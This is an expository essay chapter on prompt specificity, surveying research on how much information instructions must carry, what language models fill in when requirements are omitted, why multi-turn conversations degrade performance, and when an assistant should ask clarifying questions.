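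In *Towards improved lossy image compression*, Bhown, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018) had one person describe a picture in a text chat while another tried to recreate it from images on the internet. The describer could send links and watch the work in progress, and the other person could talk back. For 13 pictures, the compressed chats took up between 0.9 and 6.6 kilobytes, while most of the original files were over 1,000 kilobytes. A hundred people then rated their satisfaction with each copy from 1 to 10. A sketch of a wolf scored 8.25, but a face scored only 2.95, perhaps because people will accept a different wolf more readily than a different person.

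The method worked better when similar pictures were publicly available, as with the Eiffel Tower. Like the manager's "the usual", a link to such a picture is short but gives the listener a lot of detail. The sizes exclude everything the second person said, so they understate how much communication the copies required.

Image generators can work from even less text. In *Why Compress What You Can Generate?*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a model describe each of ten photographs in at most 30 words, and GPT-4o drew a new picture from each description. The text used about 0.001 bits per pixel, or roughly 1,000 bits for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The new pictures kept much of the meaning of the originals but often differed in layout and detail, and longer descriptions often failed to fix this.

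### Testing the theorem

The lower bound σ + Δ can't be right when specificity is low. A person who would accept any symbol on the sea chart needs to say nothing, yet the formula requires at least 0.25 bits. Now suppose she needs a land symbol (the house or the tree) half the time and a sea symbol (the anchor or the buoy) the other half, and either one of the pair will do. The task specificity is 1 bit. Under the same assumptions about everyday language, "land" has a probability of 3/4 and takes 0.42 bits, while "sea" has a probability of 1/4 and takes 2 bits. The average is 1.21 bits, below the formula's minimum of 1.25.

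The gap is the extra length needed to describe the envisioned output in full. A vaguer description needs less extra length, so it is a mistake to add the whole gap at every level of specificity. Correcting this raises the threshold, which means words can remain the shorter option for more detailed tasks than the theorem allows.

Correcting the length of formal specifications has the opposite effect. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a formal expression may stand for a set of objects. For example, one line of code can fill a canvas with a random shade of blue, so a user who would accept any plain blue picture doesn't have to list 187,500 values. If a formal language could always leave details open like this, it might need only σ + R bits. The σ cancels out when we compare this with σ + Δ, so if R were smaller than Δ, the formal language would be at least as short for every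 task and there would be no crossover. The theorem therefore depends on formal specifications being complete, which is reasonable for a grid of pixels but less so for code.

Even under the theorem's assumptions, a task can exceed the threshold σ\* only if the formal language's redundancy R is smaller than the gap Δ. Otherwise σ\* is at least H(Y), the upper limit on task specificity. Wagner and colleagues state this condition and expect it to hold because people design formal languages for particular domains, but they don't measure the gap for images. They show that the condition holds for white noise, in which every pixel is random, because the pixel values have no redundancy and so any gap is enough.

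Photographs are a harder case. Delétang and colleagues report that PNG, a common image format, compressed the same pieces of photographs to 58.5% of their original size, compared with 43.4% for Chinchilla. If those figures applied to the 250 by 250 image, PNG would use at least 226,500 bits more than necessary. A user could also write "use these pixel values" and paste them in, which would make her request only one phrase longer than the formal specification. Wagner and colleagues would count this as a hybrid of the two kinds of language, which they recommend.

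Bits are also a poor measure of effort. A photographer specifies millions of bits by pressing a button, while writing code takes training. Wagner and colleagues accept that the effort of learning a formal language may raise the threshold, but think a crossover would remain.

### Adding shared context

None of these objections affects the simpler claim that the words must carry at least σ bits. That claim assumes the user's words are the generator's only evidence of what she has in mind, but it may also have other evidence, such as the earlier pictures for the same children's book. Wagner and colleagues discuss shared knowledge but leave it out of their chain, so the bound derived next extends their argument and is not their result.

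Let C be the context that the listener has. The output now depends on both the context and the words, so the data-processing inequality becomes

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C, U) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; U | C).

The last term is the information that the words add for a listener who already knows the context. An acceptable output still has to carry σ bits, which gives

I(Y; U | C) ≥ σ − I(Y; C).

The words must therefore supply at least the task specificity, σ, minus the information the context already reveals. Picking out one of the eight pictures in the example takes 3 bits. If the earlier pictures in the book show that the user wants a drawing, the context supplies 1 bit and her words must supply the other 2. If the context reveals σ bits or more, the bound doesn't require her to say anything.

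When only the exact picture will do, σ equals H(Y), and the bound becomes the uncertainty about the picture that remains once the listener knows the context. This agrees with Piantadosi and colleagues, who argue that context reduces what words must convey. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) summarises their argument in the same form.

C includes only what varies from one request to another. Dogs have four legs whoever the user is, so that fact is already part of the prior. A generator whose prior captures general facts very well can therefore still require a long prompt from a user whose earlier work it has had no access to.

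When speaker and listener have different contexts, the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the average added message length only if the speaker knows the listener's probabilities or the listener can say when to stop. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) studies the case where neither condition holds and the speaker knows only that the listener's probabilities differ from hers by at most some factor. Her message then has to work for every listener within that range.

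If the factor is 16, the divergence is at most 4 bits. Guaranteeing that the listener never makes a mistake can take up to 10 bits more than the entropy of the messages, and allowing one mistake in four reduces the maximum extra to 7 bits. Braverman and Juba prove that for large factors, no method can do much better in the worst case.

### How prompts change over repeated attempts

Wagner and colleagues support their theory with an earlier study that one of them co-wrote, *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023). The researchers collected prompts that people had sent to the image generator Midjourney in early 2023 and grouped them into 107,051 series of attempts at the same picture. Most people stopped after one or two attempts, so the researchers measured trends in the 645 series with at least ten.

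Prompts became longer and grammatically more complex on average. They averaged 16.7 words when people liked the image enough to request it in high resolution, compared with 14.8 for the rest. Some of the added words described details the user had left out. Others, such as "8K" and "cinematic", added little content, and people may have used them because they produced better images in Midjourney. The researchers found evidence for both explanations and describe the effects as small.

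They also found that series that began with long prompts often got shorter and ended up about as long as those that began with short ones, which fits less well with the idea that people keep adding detail. Chance probably explains part of the shortening, since someone who starts with an unusually long prompt is likely to write a shorter one later.

The overall trend is still the reverse of that in the tangram games, where descriptions shrank from 41 words to 8. The bound with shared context suggests why. Each round of a tangram game added to what the partners shared, so they needed to say less in the next. Midjourney did not adapt to the user over the attempts, so she had to put what she had learned into the next prompt.

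A controlled experiment from December 2023 shows that longer prompts can help. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people each tried at least ten times to reproduce a target image with either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, neither of which remembered earlier attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the gap in length grew over the attempts.

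The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and got about half of the improvement, so the other half came from people writing differently for the newer model. But the prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so adding information to an instruction helps only if the recipient can use it.

In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge before passing them to DALL-E 3. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, and GPT-4 had often added details or changed the meaning. GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target, so by the data-processing inequality it could not add information about the target. At best, it could make the prompt easier for DALL-E 3 to use.

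Current systems can draw out longer descriptions by asking questions. In one session described in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the user answered questions by choosing among pictures. After six rounds of image generation, the prompt was 160 words long and eight times as detailed as the first. That is about 1,000 characters, which can carry at most 5,000 bits. People's prompts therefore contain far fewer bits than the 1.5 million in the small image, and their growth is weak evidence for a crossover.

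*Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) provides direct evidence by comparing words with other ways of specifying a picture. Users preferred text for changes to the whole image, such as its lighting. For small local changes, text often took repeated trial and error, and drawing on the image worked better. This fits the advice to combine words with sketches, whether or not the theorem's threshold is correct.

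### A score for how much an instruction narrows the output

Task specificity depends on what the user would accept, which is hard to observe. In *Task-Specificity Score*, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026) define a related quantity that a program can calculate from an instruction, an input and an output. They measure how much more likely the output is under the real instruction than under other plausible instructions for the same input.

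For each example, a language model writes four alternative instructions without seeing the output. A second model then estimates the probability of the output under each instruction, and the score is

log(probability under the real instruction / average probability under the alternatives).

Suppose a short answer has a probability of 0.08 under the real instruction and 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 under four alternatives. The alternatives average 0.02, so the answer is four times as likely under the real instruction, and the score is 2 bits. If the same sentence works equally well as a summary of a passage and as an answer to a question about it, the score is close to zero. Averaged over many examples, the score approximates the mutual information between instruction and output for a listener who already has the input. The input plays the same role as C in the bound with shared context.

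Kadasi and colleagues used the score to choose training examples for three small models (Gemma-3-1B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B). They also tested a version of the score that uses harder alternatives and favours outputs to which the scoring model assigns high probability. They used three datasets for each model. When they kept 5% of the data, a method based on one of the two scores did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and random selection did best in the other. The gains over random selection averaged only 0.7 points on a combined benchmark score of roughly 130 to 160. Some of the gain may be luck, because they compared random selection with the best of several methods in each case.

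The score also depends on the scoring model and on the alternatives. If the alternatives are implausible, almost any instruction will seem to narrow the output a great deal. A high score doesn't show that the instruction contains enough information. "Draw a Dalmatian facing left" may narrow the output considerably, but a user who cares about the background and not the direction would still need to describe the background.

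## Prompts with requirements left out: what language models fill in

A user needs to describe a picture's background only if the model might otherwise produce one she would reject. Similarly, someone who asks a language model to plan a trip to China probably wants to hear about visas, but she doesn't need to say so if the model always mentions them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt omits, and whether they still do so after the model or the rest of the prompt changes.

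They were mainly concerned with developers, who write one prompt for an application that many people use. An ordinary user can reject a bad answer and try again, but a developer's prompt has to work for requests the developer never sees.

### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

Yang and colleagues chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They drew up 20 requirements for each. Some came from existing prompts. GPT-4o generated the rest, either by predicting what could go wrong or by analyzing the mistakes of three smaller models, and human annotators picked out the important ones. The travel requirements included a friendly tone, visa rules and weather warnings.

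Every prompt consisted of a one-line task and 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated through the list so that each requirement appeared in exactly half of the prompts, which let them compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt included it and when it didn't. A program or another language model checked each answer against all 20. A person who reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them.

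The main comparison used Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The table shows how this rate varied with the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Number of requirements | Cases in which models almost always met it unprompted |
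|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 24 | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| Proposed by imagining failures | 14 | 40.0% |
| Proposed after studying mistakes | 25 | 21.5% |

Models often opened with a summary or avoided special characters without being asked, though the figure for format is based on only five requirements. They met conditional requirements, such as warning about weather that could disrupt a planned activity, much less often. The 22.9% figure for these requirements overstates how well models did, because the checks counted a conditional requirement as met whenever its condition didn't arise.

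The 41.1% depends on the mix of requirements, so it doesn't estimate how much of a typical prompt is unnecessary. Of the 60 requirements, 25 were on the list because smaller models had failed to meet them. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the rate was 25.1%. The 65.2% for existing prompts is better evidence of what people write unnecessarily. Developers, like the people who asked for "the small blue pin", often include words that the listener doesn't need.

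### The model's defaults as a prior

A model's default behaviour acts as its prior. By the log₂ rule, if the model covers visas in 95% of its answers without being asked, the prompt needs to supply only about 0.07 bits to specify that requirement. If it gives safety advice for solo travellers in 25%, the prompt needs to supply 2 bits.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models meet unstated format requirements because developers have trained them to do by default what nearly everyone wants. The need for a weather warning is harder to anticipate because it depends on the place, date and activity. A model's guesses about unstated requirements are therefore most likely to be right when the user wants what most users want.

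Small risks add up, however. Suppose a prompt omits 20 requirements and the model meets each one 98% of the time, which counts as a success in the study. If the failures are independent, only about 67% of the answers (0.98²⁰) will meet all 20.

The prior also changes with the rest of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing different sets of requirements, the rate at which models met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them. After the researchers excluded those conflicts, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones.

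A new version of the model can also change the prior. In a comparison of three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that a reader could skim between the May and August 2024 versions.

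Suppose an update halves the chance that a model meets some unstated requirement, from 90% to 45%. The information that the prompt must supply rises from 0.15 bits to 1.15. If a developer tested the old version and left the requirement out, her unchanged prompt now falls short by one more bit. The office manager had the same problem when she said "the usual" to a new assistant, but she knew that the assistant was new. The developer may not know that the model has changed, because companies sometimes update models without announcing it.

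Reading a few answers won't reliably reveal the omission either. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests and the model fails to meet it in half of those cases. Each answer then has a 10% chance of exposing the problem. The chance that none of *n* answers exposes it is 0.9ⁿ, so a developer would have to read 29 answers to bring that chance below 5%, even if they noticed every failure.

### Stating everything

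Writing down all the requirements does not ensure that a model will meet them. Yang and colleagues tested prompts containing 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. When requirements were given one at a time, the models met 98.7% of them on average. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%, a fall of 19 points.

Some requirements conflicted with each other. For example, an explanation that a beginner can follow leaves less room to describe how the code handles errors. But others were followed less often without any obvious conflict. When the instruction to use analogies and examples was part of a long list, GPT-4o was 81.3 percentage points less likely to follow it.

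Listing many requirements can still work better than leaving some out. In health advice and lesson planning, models met 78.5% of requirements when the prompt listed 19, but only 59.5% of those that a prompt left out. The best instructions to cut are those that tell the model to do what it would do anyway.

To find them, Yang and colleagues used a program that tries different subsets of the requirements and uses the results to choose which to try next. It tested nine of the more than half a million possible subsets of 19 requirements, and scored each prompt on all 20 requirements, including those the prompt omitted. A second program used the same scores to reword, merge and reorder the requirements, keeping most of them. The table gives the share of requirements that Llama-3.3-70B met with each kind of prompt, and the prompt's length in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes).

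| Prompt | Code | Travel | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 requirements | 75.4% (342 tokens) | 80.3% (299) | 83.5% (303) |
| Selected requirements | 77.3% (187) | 81.0% (170) | 92.2% (147) |
| Rewritten requirements | 84.2% (337) | 81.1% (281) | 91.3% (220) |

Selecting improved the result by an average of 3.8 points and rewriting by 5.8. Yang and colleagues report the average of the two, a 4.8% improvement. They also report that selecting used 43% fewer tokens, although the lengths in the table imply a slightly larger saving. Most of the gain from selecting came from the product descriptions. For code and travel advice, the shorter prompts worked about as well as the long ones, so their main advantage is that they cost less to run.

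The selecting program dropped 77% of format requirements, compared with 53% of requirements overall, as it should if models already meet most format requirements by default. But its choices suit the defaults of one version of Llama, and performance is most likely to drop on unstated requirements when the model changes. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing the model against all of them after every update.

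### Long lists and newer models

Models from 2026 still have trouble with long lists of requirements. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Qwen. The user adds requirements over the course of each conversation, and the final answer has to meet all of them.

Half of the benchmark uses exact rules, such as putting a keyword at a particular position in the text. The models produced a fully correct answer for 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Their success on each individual rule stayed between 33% and 40%, so fully correct answers became rarer because there were more rules to break, not because each rule became harder to follow.

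The other half is closer to the requirements that Yang and colleagues studied, with instructions about things like tone, audience and scope. Here the models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. They met every requirement in 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements, but in only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it had an advantage because it wrote these tasks and was one of the three judges, and because the researchers kept only tasks it could solve.

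Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's success rate on the exact rules from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its responses several times as long.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) extends the test to 12 simultaneous rules and 15 models. The strongest model followed every rule less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Given eight rules, one model followed about 41% of them on average, yet it followed all eight in 5.7% of its answers. If its failures were independent, that rate would be below 0.1%, so they evidently cluster in the same answers.

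That study also found that no way of selecting or arranging the rules prevented the collapse. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result, because their program gained by removing requirements that Llama met anyway. Dropping an arbitrary rule that the model wouldn't follow by default brings no such gain, because the model will then usually break it.

The best order for a list of requirements also depends on the model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed requirements near the start more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on those near the end. Nearly all the models did worse once the list had more than 15 requirements. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test with 80 rules, in which almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule.

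### The same information in pieces

A user can also avoid a long prompt by starting with a rough request and adding details as the conversation goes on. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether this works by giving models the same information either all at once or in pieces.

In one of their problems, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours to reach 60. In the version split into pieces, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have divided 60 by 20 and answered 3 hours.

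The researchers split 600 instructions in this way, covering six kinds of task, and gave them to 15 models. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so that it could respond to a question from the model. As a control, each model also received the pieces together as a bulleted list. Ten runs for each instruction and format produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

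| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, spreading the information over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. Putting it all in a single list lowered them by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Scores fell in the longer conversations even though a model could attempt an answer at every turn and received credit for its best one (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*).

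Much of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only 16% worse than its best runs with the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The pieces were often enough for a correct answer, but whether the model gave one depended heavily on chance.

### Early guesses that persist

Laban and colleagues think models fill in missing details too early, propose a complete solution, and keep relying on it after the user supplies facts that contradict it. In the code and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems on which models waited may have been different from those they answered early.

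A smaller experiment gives better evidence. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one list and 59.1 when it received them one by one. When the user then repeated everything in a final message, the score rose to 76.6. That message contained the same facts as the single list, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the conversation before it. In translation, by contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost little or nothing when they received a document two sentences at a time, since a new sentence seldom makes the translation of an earlier one wrong.

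Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the early guesses are a reasonable response to missing information. In their view, a model that lacks details assumes the user wants what an average user would want, and developers have trained it to offer a provisional answer instead of repeatedly asking for more. They argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can fix this, because the missing details are not in the conversation. This explains the first few turns well and matches what Yang and colleagues found about defaults, but it doesn't explain why models still fail at the end, when they have every detail.

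In their proposed remedy, a second model that has learned from earlier failed conversations rewrites the whole exchange as one explicit instruction and passes it to the model that does the task. This adds information about how the user tends to express herself and spares the model doing the task from revising its own earlier answers, so the remedy may work for either reason.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to handle instructions that arrive in pieces, using their own answers to the same instructions given in full. This largely closed the performance gap between the two formats for five models, including the small Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss seems to be more a learned behavior than a fixed limit.

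Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on current models, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. Laban suspects that real users, who sometimes change their minds, would cause larger losses than the simulated ones.

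Xu and colleagues' results help rule out simple forgetting as the cause. In their conversations of four to ten turns, models followed rules from the first message as often as those from the last. But a strong model had written the earlier replies in advance, so the tested models had no mistaken guesses of their own to correct.

Scores rose by only about 1% when a model was told in advance that the user would probably reveal her needs gradually. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. The tangram players, by contrast, could begin with a rough description and repair it with their partner's help. If the office manager has corrected her assistant's plan for the backups three times, she may do better to start again with all her corrections in one message.

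## Block building and image requests: when to infer and when to ask

A model can avoid a wrong early guess by asking a clarification question before acting, though answering takes the speaker some effort. An assistant that asks about everything may be more trouble than doing the job oneself, so it has to judge when a guess is good enough.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game, Build What I Mean, in which the best choice can be calculated. The player places coloured blocks on a grid, following written instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which eight are complete and 12 leave out either a colour or a number of blocks.

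For example, the player builds a stack of three blue blocks, and the speaker then asks for a stack of two blocks beside it without mentioning a colour. The natural guess is blue, because people expect colour and height to carry over from the previous structure unless the speaker says otherwise. Pia leaves out a detail only when carrying it over gives the right structure, so this approach works for all 12 of her incomplete instructions, but it works for only 4 of Lisa's 12. After every build, the player sees the structure the speaker had in mind.

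### The threshold for asking

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The player may ask one question per instruction, losing 5 points but always getting a correct answer.

If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. Asking and then building correctly earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. The two are equal at *p* = 0.75, so the player should ask if *p* is lower and guess if it is higher.

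The natural guess is always right with Pia, so asking a question wastes 5 points. With Lisa, the natural guess is right a third of the time and guessing loses an average of 3.3 points, so the player should ask. The table shows what three strategies would earn if the player made no building mistakes.

| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, always make the natural guess | 200 | 40 | 240 |
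| Ask whenever a detail is missing | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Guess with Pia, ask Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |

The player doesn't know at first which speaker is reliable, but can find out quickly. Suppose the player starts out considering every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for how often the natural guess is right for a given speaker. If the guess would have been right in all of the first *n* cases, the probability that it will be right in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This reaches 0.75 after two cases and 0.8 after three, so the player needs to ask Pia only two or three questions.

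### What the models and people did

Bila and colleagues tested three models from 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns and the scoring rules.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

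GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail, whoever the speaker was. Claude asked Lisa only one more question than it asked Pia. All three scored below the 240 points a player would get by never asking and always making the natural guess. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower, because it lost almost 120 points by asking questions and still made mistakes after receiving the answers. These averages come from only four sessions per model, so small differences between them mean little.

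In a separate experiment, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each build. When an instruction was incomplete, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower, and Claude's were only 0.1 lower. The speaker made no difference to the ratings for complete instructions, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini evidently gave Lisa lower ratings because of what she left out. Yet when they could ask questions, neither asked Lisa noticeably more than Pia.

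One possible reason is that a lower rating can still be too high. GPT-5.1's ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions averaged about 2.75 out of 4, which seems generous when the natural guess fails two times in three. To decide whether to ask, a model also has to turn its doubt into a probability and weigh it against the penalty for asking, which the rating task didn't require. The request for a rating may also have prompted the models to review the speaker's record.

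The models' comments on the speakers suggest another reason. The comments described Lisa as leaving out more information, although both speakers left out the same amount. A model that attributes the difference between the speakers to the number of omissions has no reason to treat Pia's omissions differently, and may ask whenever a detail is missing.

People adjusted somewhat more than Claude did. In the human version of the game, participants could type questions but received no answers, so asking couldn't help them. Half of them still asked at least one. These 40 people averaged about 7.4 questions with Lisa and 5.5 with Pia. That is 35% more questions with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 12% more for Claude. The participants didn't play for the same points as Claude, so their behaviour doesn't show how close people would come to the best strategy. Mayn also found that people quickly adapt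 to how a particular speaker uses language, some more than others.

Such adaptation matters because reasoning about a speaker's choice of words can mislead a listener if the speaker didn't choose them cooperatively, as Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues point out in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*. The office manager's assistant should infer what a colleague left out if that colleague's omissions have always been safe, and check with the colleague if they have caused trouble.

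### The value of a question

In the block game, asking a question always reveals the one missing detail. With a real request, an assistant usually has many possible questions and must decide which are worth the user's time.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement the assistant can expect from hearing the answer:

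V(a | h) = E[max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is a possible result, and U(y) is the value of that result to the user. E is a probability-weighted average, and max_y means the assistant picks the result with the highest expected value. The first half of the formula is the expected value of the best result after the user answers, averaged over the possible answers. The second half is the expected value of the best result the assistant can produce now.

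Their example is a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture will advertise furniture, the table probably matters more.

To put made-up numbers on this, suppose the table is equally likely to be oak or pine, and the food equally likely to be eggs or pancakes. A perfect picture is worth 10 points, the wrong wood takes off 8, and the wrong food takes off 1. Without asking, the assistant can expect 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 points. Knowing the wood raises this to 9.5, so asking about it is worth 4 points. Knowing the food raises it only to 6, so asking about it is worth 0.5. If each question takes off 1 point for the user's effort, the assistant should ask about the wood and guess the food.

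Both answers supply exactly 1 bit, so the number of bits doesn't show how much the user cares about an answer. An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be useless. In the gem game, for example, learning which gem the player wants doesn't help if she needs the same yellow key for all three gems she might want.

The threshold in the block game is a special case of this formula. A question there is worth 10 − (20*p* − 10) = 20(1 − *p*) points, which exceeds its cost of 5 when *p* is below 0.75. More generally, when an answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask if

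(1 − p) × (difference between a right and a wrong result) > cost of the question.

If the manager needs one minute to answer a question but would lose 500 minutes to a wrong deletion, her assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a program called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and simulates how she would answer a possible question under each meaning. The program then asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When GPT-5.4-mini answered ambiguous questions, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

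REVOIR was also tested on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. Using Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. The users in both tests were simulated, so the reduction in questions may differ for real people.

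REVOIR also accounts for whether the user can correct a mistake. Suppose that in the block game, the player lost only 5 points for correcting a wrong structure, instead of 10 for getting it wrong. Asking would always lose 5 points, while guessing would lose 5 only when the guess was wrong, so guessing first would never be worse on average. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in tests with the small Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that reduced its total number of questions and corrections. The same reasoning supports showing the manager a draft email without asking about its tone, but not sending it without asking.

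More reasoning alone did not make GPT-5.4-mini good at judging when to ask. When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings, and its accuracy improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the extra effort on formulating a better answer, without considering whether it needed more information.

### Training a model to ask

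To train a model to ask useful questions, a developer needs to know what the user left out. Pranav M R and colleagues know this because they remove the information themselves.

Each task starts with a very detailed description of a photograph, which a language model splits into separate details, each with a yes-or-no test such as "Is the car red?" Between 1 and 15 of these details are hidden, and a model writes a short, natural request from the rest. The assistant sees only this request. It questions a simulated user, who knows the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about. The assistant then writes a description for an image generator, and its reward is the share of hidden details that appear in that description.

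The assistant, Qwen3-8B, makes 32 attempts at each request during training. The method reinforces attempts that recover more than average and discourages those that recover less. A detail the assistant could have guessed from the request tends to appear in most attempts, so recovering it earns little credit.

On 78 new requests, the assistant asked one question per hidden detail. Training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 13.6% after training and 14.8% before, so it had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better. It was less good at deciding when to stop asking. When it chose how many questions to ask, it usually asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

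The researchers then ran a preregistered study, with their plan published in advance. The 76 participants used each assistant, trained and untrained, three times, for a total of 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered up to 15 questions, with the option to stop at any time. The table shows averages per session. Similarity has a maximum of 1, and the gains compare the final result with the participant's first request.

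| Measure | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the picture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled the gains in similarity while asking fewer questions, and saved people about a minute and a half per session. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so counting questions alone would exaggerate how much effort it saved. The similarity gains were also small in absolute terms, and the researchers didn't ask whether people were more satisfied with the pictures.

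The study compares one small model with its own untrained version, so it doesn't show whether the method would improve a much stronger model. It also doesn't fully test the idea behind the breakfast example. The reward counted every hidden detail equally, although the procedure was more likely to hide important ones. Participants could also see the target photograph, while someone who wants a picture of breakfast may not have decided on the wood.

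### Asking or saying more at the start

A user could avoid all these questions by giving the details upfront. Lisa needed only one extra word, such as "yellow", whenever the colour changed. Stating a detail early usually takes less effort when the speaker knows that the listener would otherwise get it wrong.

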